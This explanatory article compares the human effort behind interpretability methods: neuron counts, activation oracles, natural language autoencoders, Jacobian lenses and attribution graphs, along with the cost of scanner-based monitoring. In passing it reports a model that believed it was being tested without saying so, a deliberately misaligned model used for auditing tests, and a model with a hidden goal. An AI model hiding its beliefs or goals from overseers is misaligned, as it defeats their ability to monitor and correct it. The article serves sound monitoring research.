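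A group of researchers posting as inneratom-ai studied a different question, how many neurons a model uses at once. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), they tested 23 models. They kept only the most active neurons on each token and counted how many each model needed to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. They took that limit from a technical paper by Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, whose figures on this point came from a single model.

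| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. Part of the difference between families comes from their size ranges, since the largest Gemma model is 100 times the size of the smallest, while the largest Granite model is only four times the size of the smallest.

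Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to explain most of Llama's choice between "is" and "are". Analyst time depends more on how that number grows with model size than on the full count of 286,000 neurons for one token. Reading all 286,000 at a minute each would take nearly 4,800 hours, but this is a poor estimate of an analyst's work because the count covers everything that affects the model's predictions at that token. The results also don't contradict the claim that each neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai plan to test next.

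The researchers did find a reason to be careful with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Neurons inside an expert can look specialised partly because they receive only certain tokens. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when the researchers sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, supports part of Cammarata's view. Linsefors expects models to squeeze many concepts into the residual stream, the shared channel through which layers pass information, but not into the MLP neurons. One argument is that doing this everywhere would create too much noise.

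If Linsefors is right, analysts could have readable neurons and still struggle to see how one affects another, because the signals between them would travel through the crowded channel. Ameisen and colleagues had a related problem with transcoder features. Interference produced many of the connection weights between the features, which made the weights hard to interpret without looking at a particular prompt. Readable neurons would save a lot of labelling time, but probably much less of the time analysts spend on tracing and testing.

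### Cheaper ways to look inside a model

An auditor who wants to know which concepts were active at some point in a conversation may not need a circuit, because several newer methods give an answer in words.

| Method | Takes in | Returns | Human work per query | Evidence of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Internal activity and a question | An answer in words | Asking, reading and checking | Agreed with another method in the 491 case |
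| Natural language autoencoder | Internal activity at one point | A description in words | Reading and checking | Helped agents beat baselines in auditing tests |
| Jacobian lens | Internal activity at one layer | Words for the concepts represented there | Reading and checking | The newer version finds intermediate steps more reliably than the original |
| Attribution graph | One prompt and one output | Features, with the strength of each link | 1–2 hours to annotate, plus testing | Intervention tests; about a quarter of prompts give a satisfying explanation |

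Nobody seems to have published the human time per query for the first three. Reading a short answer might take a minute, and at that rate a person could read 480 in the 8 hours it takes to explain one prompt. Checking whether an answer is true could take much longer.

Anthropic presented activation oracles in December 2025 as language models trained to answer questions about their own activity. An investigator can ask the specific question of interest, such as whether the model represented a statement as false. No single accuracy figure could cover every possible question, and many questions about internal activity have no independent answer for comparison.

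Another difficulty is that the oracle's answer can draw on its own training as well as the activity it is given. Suppose an investigator gives it activity from the Dallas prompt and asks which state is involved. The oracle could answer "Texas" because the model had computed "Texas", or because the activity contained only "Dallas" and the oracle itself linked Dallas to Texas. The swap from Texas to California tells these cases apart, since it makes the real model answer "Sacramento".

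In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words, without being given a question about it. They trained another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A description that leaves out too much makes the reconstruction worse, so training pushes the first copy to include more information.

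The method helped Anthropic find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported those findings. On a benchmark where agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions beat the baselines, sometimes without access to the model's training data.

But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the describing model can describe thoughts that aren't there, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given phrase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, which suggests that they aren't mostly made up, but this finding doesn't help an auditor decide whether a particular sentence is right.

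The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that Anthropic introduced in 2026 with research on a "workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts missing from the model's output. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each number in one list changes when each number in another list changes slightly. The lens averages such tables over many token positions to get one fixed table for each layer, then uses that table to turn the layer's activity into words. On the Dallas prompt, a good readout from a middle layer might include "Texas".

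The averaging is a weakness because some positions give very noisy values. For example, if four positions gave rates of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 20.5, their average would be 5.5, although three of the four are close to 0.5. The J++ lens, an improved version that Anthropic published in October 2026, sorts the activity at each layer into clusters, calculates a table for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly discards the bad clusters. It also filters out misleading words. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did, but that comparison doesn't show how often it is wrong.

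### What a traced circuit adds

Seeing "Texas" in a readout doesn't show that "Dallas" caused it, or that the model used it to reach "Austin". An attribution graph estimates the strength of both links. It also showed the shortcut that bypasses "Texas", which a list of active concepts would miss. In the chocolate soup case, a lens or an oracle might have correctly identified the hidden goal without showing that it was only a minor cause of the answer.

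Researchers can also test a readout with interventions, such as changing the activity that represents "Texas" and checking how the model's output changes. This makes the less labor-intensive methods more convincing, but it adds back some of the human work they were meant to avoid.

Even with the lens, a person would need 83 hours to read all 60,000 possible readouts from a 1,000-token reply by a 60-layer model, at five seconds each. In practice, software has to do the scanning, and people see only what it flags. Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activity into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

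Unreliable scanning also creates work for analysts. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 transcripts involve a worrying thought, and a scanner flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 900 real cases and 4,950 false alarms. Attempting one graph for each flag, at two hours each, would take 11,700 hours, or six and a half analyst-years. Halving the time per graph would save 5,850 of those hours. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would save 8,910.
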